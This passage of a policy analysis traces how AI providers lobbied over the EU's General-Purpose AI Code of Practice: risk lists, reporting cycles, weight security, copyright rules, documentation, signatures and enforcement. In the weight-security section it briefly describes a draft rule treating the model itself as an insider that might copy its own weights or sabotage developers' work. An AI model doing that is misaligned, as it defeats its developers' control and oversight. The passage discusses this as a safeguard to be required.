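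The argument fits manipulation less well. To manipulate someone over a long conversation, a model has to follow what the person says and adapt to it, and more capable models are likely to be better at this. Researchers can test this ability by having a model talk with volunteers and comparing their opinions or choices with those of a control group. How many people a real campaign reaches depends on the product and its users, but the same is true of cyberattacks, which Microsoft did not ask to remove from the risk list.

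Microsoft also pointed out that Article 5 of the Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. This was a fair challenge to the chairs, who had cited other laws as a reason for shortening the list. But fraudsters and foreign propaganda services may ignore the ban and be beyond the authorities' reach, and the provider can still limit what its model will do for them.

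The chairs rejected Microsoft's request. The final text requires every provider to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission's final chapter defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions.

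### Reports, deadlines and performance indicators

Companies also objected to the amount of work. The second draft's performance indicators often set a numerical target, and several tasks had to be repeated every six months. Some of these involved the Safety and Security Framework, a provider's standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The table tracks the main disputes.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Companies' request | Final text |
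|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating evaluations | At least every six months | After relevant changes | Only after material changes | Updated Model Report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Checking that the provider follows its Framework | Six months after each release | No separate check | Remove | Part of a yearly assessment |
| Checking that the Framework is adequate | Every six months, or sooner for a new model | Yearly, or sooner after material changes | Yearly | Yearly, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
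| Early assessment for a new model | Framework check within four weeks of notifying the AI Office | Same deadline, with details of the model | Remove | Only the Framework is due within four weeks |
| Performance indicators | Dozens proposed | None | Simplify or remove many | None |
| Engineering hours for drawing out a model's abilities | 75% or 33% of the hours on the largest non-safety project | No fixed share | Remove | No fixed share |
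| Near-misses | Reporting encouraged | Part of reports on serious incidents | Make voluntary | Included if monitoring connects them to an incident |

The engineering-hour figures were for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test, for instance by giving it tools or better instructions. If a provider's largest ordinary project took 40,000 hours, the target for the most serious risks would have been 30,000 hours. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected that such percentages would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The objection had technical merit, because a provider that automated its tests and got better results in half the time would have moved further from the target.

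The chairs dropped the figures because they did not suit the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". The final text requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could achieve. This describes a good test better, but the AI Office will find it harder to check than a number of hours.

The chairs dropped most of the other indicators because they considered them "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without achieving its purpose. For example, one target was that 80 percent of the evaluations reported for the most serious risks should be state of the art, which a provider could have met by leaving its older tests out of the report. The chairs had labelled the indicators "potential" and preliminary, and they later wrote that some participants had mistaken those on internal responsibilities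 for requirements.

The joint paper called the six-month evaluation cycle "overly burdensome" and warned that it would take safety staff away from more useful work. The objection has some merit, because the same test on an unchanged model will usually give much the same result. But the second draft also called for providers to take account of better testing methods, recent incidents and what they had learned from the model's use, all of which can reveal a danger in a model that hasn't changed.

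The third draft replaced the fixed cycle with triggers, to avoid what the chairs called "unnecessary work". Providers therefore had to notice for themselves when an earlier assessment no longer held. The final text keeps the triggers but restores a six-month deadline for updating the reports on a provider's most capable models. A provider can skip the update if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The chairs' reason for restoring the deadline is not on record, because the final chapter, unlike the drafts, has no notes explaining its changes.

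Companies asked to abolish adherence assessments, which checked whether a company had followed its own Framework, mainly to reduce their work. The joint paper said that these assessments resembled compliance audits and that the Model Report already gave the AI Office enough documentation. The chairs removed them in March because many participants, especially providers, expected too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. But a provider can write a strict Framework and then fail to follow it, and a check on the Framework's contents won't reveal this. The final text restored the adherence check as part of the yearly assessment, which must cover any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. Companies still got the less frequent assessments they had asked for.

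Microsoft had a stronger case against the early assessment of new models. Measure II.9.2 of the third draft required a provider to submit forecasts of a model's abilities, any test results and plans for reducing the risks within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that the model would be classed as having systemic risk. Microsoft's April paper objected that training would usually be unfinished by then, so the assessment would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture" of the model.

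This was a correct criticism of measuring a finished model's reliability. But the chairs wanted to know whether the provider could handle the model safely during development, and the draft required only the results and plans that existed by then. Some dangers arise before release, such as theft of the weights or a model that interferes with its own safeguards. The final text requires the provider to have its Framework ready within the four weeks but drops the separate assessment. The AI Office therefore has less information about an individual model during its development than it would have under the third draft.

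The rules on near-misses, by contrast, became stricter at first. The second draft only encouraged providers to report events that had almost become serious incidents. The third required them to include any similar near-misses they knew of when reporting a serious incident, and the chairs gave no reason for the change. Microsoft complained of an "unclear scope" and said that the Act covered only confirmed incidents. The scope was vague, because the draft did not say how close an event had to come to being a serious incident. But the Act requires "relevant information" about serious incidents, and an earlier warning of the same failure is surely relevant. The final text still covers near-misses, but only as an example of patterns that a provider finds in its monitoring and can reasonably connect to the incident.

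Some reporting rules became stricter. Under the second draft, providers had to report serious incidents without undue delay. The third set deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The chairs had adapted these deadlines from the Act's rules for high-risk systems after participants asked for clearer timelines. The final text also has deadlines of two to 15 days.

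### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards, and the provider can't take the copy back. Commitment 12 of the European Commission's second draft therefore asked providers to protect unreleased weights, and secrets such as unpublished algorithms, against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The protection had to meet the third of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation.

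The draft then required providers to keep a registry of every device and location that held weights, store the weights on dedicated machines and encrypt them. Providers also had to adopt confidential computing once it was "available and practical". This technique uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is using it.

The joint paper called the commitment "overly prescriptive" and proposed that the Code set security goals instead of naming tools. This had technical merit, because a company with large shared data centres might isolate its weights just as well without dedicated machines, and a fixed list of tools can become outdated. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* made a similar proposal and suggested relying on existing technical standards for the details.

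The joint paper went further and asked the chairs to delete the measures on stored weights and on access to them, arguing that existing law protected weights as intellectual property. But intellectual property law mostly helps an owner take legal action after a theft, which is little use against an anonymous criminal group that already has the model. The Act also requires providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity, so the subject was within the Code's scope. The paper's warning about disclosing where weights were stored was also misplaced, because the draft asked providers to keep a registry, not to publish it, and another measure told them to withhold security details that could help an attacker.

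In March the chairs accepted the criticism that the rules were too prescriptive. The European Commission's third draft kept RAND's third level as the goal but turned the specific controls into examples. It also let providers prioritise the versions of a model that posed the greatest risk, such as those from late in its training. But the draft was stricter in two ways. Providers had to guard against the model itself as an insider that might copy its own weights or sabotage their work. Those that foresaw more capable attackers also had to work towards RAND's fourth level, which the second draft had only encouraged.

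The final text combines the two approaches. Each provider sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The European Commission's final chapter again lists specific protections, such as an internal registry and encryption, but a provider can replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and can phase them in as the model becomes more capable. Companies gained the freedom to choose their methods, but the measures that the joint paper proposed deleting survived in substance.

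### Models that anyone can download

The joint paper also said that Commitment 12 was "not well-suited for the open-source ecosystem", without explaining why. The commitment applied to a model's weights only until the provider published them. It could still have required pointless security measures before then if better models were already available for free, since a thief would gain little. The final text exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

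A more capable model still needs protection before its release, even if the provider plans to publish it, because testing may show that it is too dangerous to publish. If someone stole the model, the provider would no longer control whether it is published.

Other objections concerning open models were better founded. The second draft would have required providers to keep monitoring the models after retiring them, and it relied on licence terms to enforce Measure 10.5, the rule on evaluation by downstream companies. A provider can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. The joint paper also argued that such licence terms would contradict open-source principles and be impossible to comply with. In March the chairs dropped the monitoring requirement because it "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models", and made collecting information through licences optional.

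The paper also criticized the draft for using "open weight" and "open source" without defining them. The third draft added definitions. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, while a fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code and has no restrictions on its use.

These limits on what a provider can do after publication make testing beforehand more important. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the provider can add a filter or switch the model off, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The third draft suggested beginning with a closed release and publishing the weights later, a precaution that particularly suits open models.

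## Copyright, trade secrets and the decisions to sign

The Code's rules on systemic risk apply only to providers of the most powerful models, but its copyright rules apply to every provider, and its documentation rules cover all models except most open-source ones. Both the copyright and documentation rules affected large commercial interests. Authors, musicians and publishers wanted to control how their work was used, and providers didn't want competitors to learn how they had built their models.

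### The second draft's copyright measures

EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholders have not opted out. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for recognising and respecting these opt-outs. A website can opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which pages to leave alone.

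The providers' joint paper of February 2025, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, objected to the measures in the table, which are numbered as in the European Commission's second draft. It did not dispute the draft's requirement that providers obey robots.txt.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties (2.3) | Reasonable efforts to obtain and check assurances about copyright, or to examine random samples | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed robots.txt | No check |
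| Lawful access (2.4) | Reasonable efforts to ensure it, with records | No bypassing of paywalls and similar barriers | No bypassing of paywalls and similar barriers |
| Piracy sites (2.5) | Reasonable measures to avoid widely known ones | Reasonable efforts to avoid those recognised by European courts or authorities | Must avoid those recognised by European courts or authorities |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt (2.7) | Best efforts to respect them | Best efforts to respect standardised or widely adopted ones | Must respect standardised or widely adopted ones |
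| Copied output (2.9) | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation | Proportionate safeguards against infringing copies of training content |
| Complaints (2.11) | About unauthorised use of a work in training | About breaches of the Code's copyright rules | As in the third draft, and the provider must act on them |

The providers wanted to delete the measures on datasets and lawful access. They argued that these reversed the burden of proof, because developers might have to prove that they had not infringed copyright, whereas normally whoever alleges infringement has to prove it. But the draft concerned what a provider shows the AI Office, namely that it has the policy the Act requires, and did not change the burden of proof in copyright lawsuits. It is reasonable to expect a company to keep records of how it follows its own policy.

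The providers' practical objection, that many public datasets have no seller who could give assurances about them, was better. Under the draft, providers were to examine random samples of these datasets instead, but finding a novel in a sample does not show whether the person who copied it had lawful access.

The joint paper also warned that signatories might appear to accept EU copyright law for copying that took place outside the EU. This wide reach came from Recital 106 of the Act, which the draft cited. Under that recital, a provider that places a model on the EU market needs a copyright policy wherever the training took place. The second draft did not clearly separate needing a policy to sell in Europe from being liable under European copyright law for copying in California. The final chapter separates them better by telling signatories to check national copyright law before they carry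 out any relevant act in a member state's territory.

Providers also complained that the draft made the AI Office a copyright regulator, with a power to interpret the law that belongs to the courts. Some interpretation is unavoidable, because nobody can assess a copyright policy without a view of what copyright law requires. The chairs responded with disclaimers. The European Commission's final copyright chapter states that interpretation is for national courts and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice, and that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. A provider that keeps every commitment in the chapter can therefore still lose a copyright case, which limits the benefit of signing.

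The providers objected that Measure 2.7 referred to widely used opt-out standards without naming any, and that it covered opt-outs for individual works although no authoritative source records who owns the rights to what. Both points were fair, but robots.txt alone is not enough. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, explains in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that robots.txt is unsuitable for much music and film because other companies' platforms distribute it. For example, a singer whose songs are on a video site doesn't control that site's robots.txt.

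Measure 2.9 concerned overfitting, which means that a model learns its training examples too closely and may then repeat them. The providers called the concept vague and said that overfitting was sometimes desirable. It was a poor proxy for infringement, because a model can memorise one famous poem without overfitting in general, and quoting a statute word for word infringes no one's copyright. The providers thought that the companies building finished products could deal with the risk better. Yet according to COMMUNIA, both providers and civil society organisations had heavily criticised the first draft's proposal for such downstream measures.

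### The rightsholders' opposite complaint

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* reports that industry asked the chairs to require only "reasonable efforts" on dataset checks and opt-outs. The second draft already set that standard for dataset checks, and the third draft kept "best efforts" for opt-outs. Only the rule on copied output changed from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts".

More importantly, the European Commission's third draft, in March 2025, no longer required a provider to investigate whether a dataset complied with copyright law. The provider only had to look for information, for instance on the supplier's website, about whether the crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. A dataset full of pirated books could have passed this check if the pirate site's own robots.txt file allowed crawling.

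A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders rejected the draft. "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft", they wrote in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act's GPAI*. They argued that reasonable efforts could not ensure compliance with copyright law or the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May made a similar point in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. EU copyright law imposes an absolute duty to respect opt-outs, so a company that trained its models in the EU and made its best efforts to respect them could follow the Code and still infringe.

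The coalition overstated parts of its case. It claimed that the draft had entirely removed transparency about opt-outs, but providers still had to take reasonable measures to let affected rightsholders obtain this information. It also said that providers could ignore opt-outs other than robots.txt or treat them as optional, although the draft required best efforts.

The joint paper's criticism of the rule on piracy sites was more convincing. It asked for a narrower rule, partly because exclusion lists could be unreliable. The chairs then limited the rule to sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as engaging in piracy. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rights group Rättighetsalliansen objected that companies could crawl every other pirate site, and that court proceedings take a long time. A list of official decisions is more reliable than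 an informal one, but it will always be out of date.

Both camps claimed to defend the Act. Its text supports the rightsholders on the purpose of a copyright policy, which must be to comply with the law. It gives the chairs more freedom to decide how providers comply, because it does not say how a provider should check a dataset or which sites a crawler should avoid.

### The final copyright chapter

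Providers made their clearest gain on copyright when the chairs deleted the dataset check from the final text. COMMUNIA reported that the chair cited criticism from "all categories of stakeholders" at the last plenary session. Rightsholders had found the check too weak, while providers had found it too strict. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers no longer have to investigate how a supplier gathered the material in a dataset, although copyright law still applies to it.

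Industry did less well on other copyright measures. The chairs also dropped the measure on memorisation, because the word is a technical term with no legal definition. Its replacement requires signatories to use appropriate and proportionate safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. William Fry, an Irish law firm, described this as a move from reducing a risk to actively preventing it. The chairs removed the phrases "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" from the rules on opt-outs and piracy sites, making them firm commitments.

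COMMUNIA welcomed the stronger rule on opt-outs but regretted that the chapter dropped "all public disclosure commitments". That is overstated, because although providers need not publish a summary of their copyright policy, Measure 1.3 commits them to publishing information about their crawlers and notifying rightsholders when that information changes.

CCIA Europe said on the day of publication that the copyright section "has worsened". It complained of "new disproportionate measures", including complaint handling, requirements for search engines and vague processes for developing opt-outs. None of these was entirely new. The second draft already contained the complaints procedure and the passage on search engines. That passage only encourages providers to ensure that opting out of AI training doesn't harm a website's search listing. The process for agreeing on new opt-outs first appeared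 in the third draft.

Providers now had to act on complaints within a reasonable time and follow whatever opt-out methods the process produced. CCIA Europe had a point about the second requirement, because signatories commit to technical rules that do not exist yet. But AI providers take part in the discussions, and signatories have to follow an agreed method only if it is technically feasible and rightsholders have widely adopted it.

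The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, was more positive. Its policy director, Hadrien Valembois, praised the text's flexibility and its "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The alliance still wanted companies to have more time to comply. It and CCIA Europe had signed the same appeal for a simpler Code in May, but they disagreed about whether the final text stayed within the Act.

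### Model documentation and trade secrets

The alliance also welcomed the Code's protection of trade secrets, which had been central to the dispute over documentation. The second draft required providers to record a long list of facts about each model, including its size in parameters, the number and type of chips, the computing and energy used, and the results of all tests. Providers also had to record where the hardware was, who owned it, how much carbon the training emitted, and how many people had created training data and where.

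In the joint paper, the providers objected that much of this was secret and that revealing the location of data centres would create security risks. They proposed reporting a model's size, computing and energy use as ranges instead of exact figures, and replacing the test results with a general statement about any testing.

The claim that these demands went beyond the Act was only partly right. The Act's annex lists the number of parameters, the computing resources and the energy consumption, so on these points the providers were asking for less than the law appears to require. But the annex doesn't list the owners of the chips, carbon emissions or the location of data workers. The providers also had good reason to worry about who would see the figures. Under the second draft, every company that built on a model would have received its exact parameter count, and some of those companies might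 be competitors.

In the third draft, published by the European Commission in March 2025, the chairs replaced the list with a form. The form introduced ranges for the number of parameters and dropped the questions about emissions, the ownership and location of hardware, and the number of data workers. The final version, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, gives different readers different levels of detail. For a hypothetical model with 730 billion parameters, trained for 80 days on 32 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), the form would divide the information as follows.

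| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 730 billion | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Computing used in training | 2.4 × 10^25 operations | About 10^25 operations | Not included |
| Training time | 80 days, with the type of chip and total chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Not included |
| Amount of training data | 32 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens | Not included |
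| Energy used in training | Figure in megawatt-hours | Same figure | Not included |
| Origin of training data | Categories such as web crawling or user data, with a description of how the provider obtained the data | Same | Categories only |

The industry's proposal therefore succeeded for most readers but not for the AI Office, which has good reasons to want exact figures. A figure rounded to the nearest power of ten can't show whether a model is above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Office can also spot a reported figure that is too low by comparing it with the type of chip and the number of chip-days.

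Even the AI Office does not receive the form automatically. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states that the Office must request specific items, give its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. Companies building on a model get the information intended for them without having to ask the authorities, and the provider normally has 14 days to answer their further requests. The Code only encourages providers to consider publishing any of the information.

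### The decisions to sign

Meta was the first large US provider to announce that it would not sign. On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan repeated the scope objection, complained of "legal uncertainties" and said Meta shared the concerns of the European companies that had asked for a delay, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan did not name a measure that went too far, so the scope objection is hard to assess. Meta could still sign, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

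Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the Code, which it accepted in full, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Kent Walker wrote in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than it did at the start. But he remained concerned about "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and requirements that could reveal trade secrets.

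Two of these concerns, copyright and trade secrets, were also prominent in the joint paper that Google had sent to the German government in February. Both objections were weaker by July, because the chairs had removed the dataset check and left copyright law to the courts, and most readers of the documentation form would see only ranges. Walker did not say which requirements still exposed trade secrets.

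The concern about approvals is harder to interpret, because providers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model under the Code. Walker may have meant the time that assessments take before release. He did not mention outside evaluators' access to models, although the final text crosses the joint paper's red line on this. Any objection Google still had to that rule by July did not stop it from signing.

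Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter on 31 July. It called the Code's other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said its copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", as Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. For xAI, at least, copyright and documentation were a greater obstacle than the safety chapter, even though that chapter contains by far the most demanding work, including external evaluations.

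By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's list. They include Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral from Europe. Mistral had joined the appeal for a two-year pause weeks before the first signatures. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

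### Developments since the signing

The signatories formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Meta continued to seek changes from outside the taskforce. It sent the German economy ministry a three-page paper on 5 September 2025, according to Facebook Germany's lobby register entry, *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025). In the entry, which it still maintained in June 2026, Meta asks for the Code to be revised and brought into line with related guidance.

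Google also raised the scope objection against another code. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and the Commission had organised a separate voluntary code on how to do this. In its response to that code's second draft, Google wrote that many provisions still lacked "a clear legal basis" in the Act. For example, the draft called for at least two layers of marking, such as a hidden watermark and information attached to the file. Google pointed out that the Act requires only a machine-readable format and takes account of cost and technical feasibility.

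The complaint was about more than what the Act omits, because a rule that always requires two layers leaves little room to consider cost. But Google also wanted to delete some measures that the draft had already made voluntary. These couldn't impose a duty that the Act lacks, but Google's real concern was that regulators, including those in other countries, might come to treat them as the expected standard. The European Commission announced that more than 180 organisations had signed that code by the time the marking rules took effect in August 2026.

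Companies did obtain a delay to other parts of the AI Act. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

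The AI Office can now demand information, examine models and order changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the preceding year, the office relied on technical discussions with providers about how they assessed and reduced systemic risks, according to the European Commission.

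On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When answering these requests, full signatories can draw on the records they keep under the Code, while Meta and other non-signatories have to rely on records they designed themselves.
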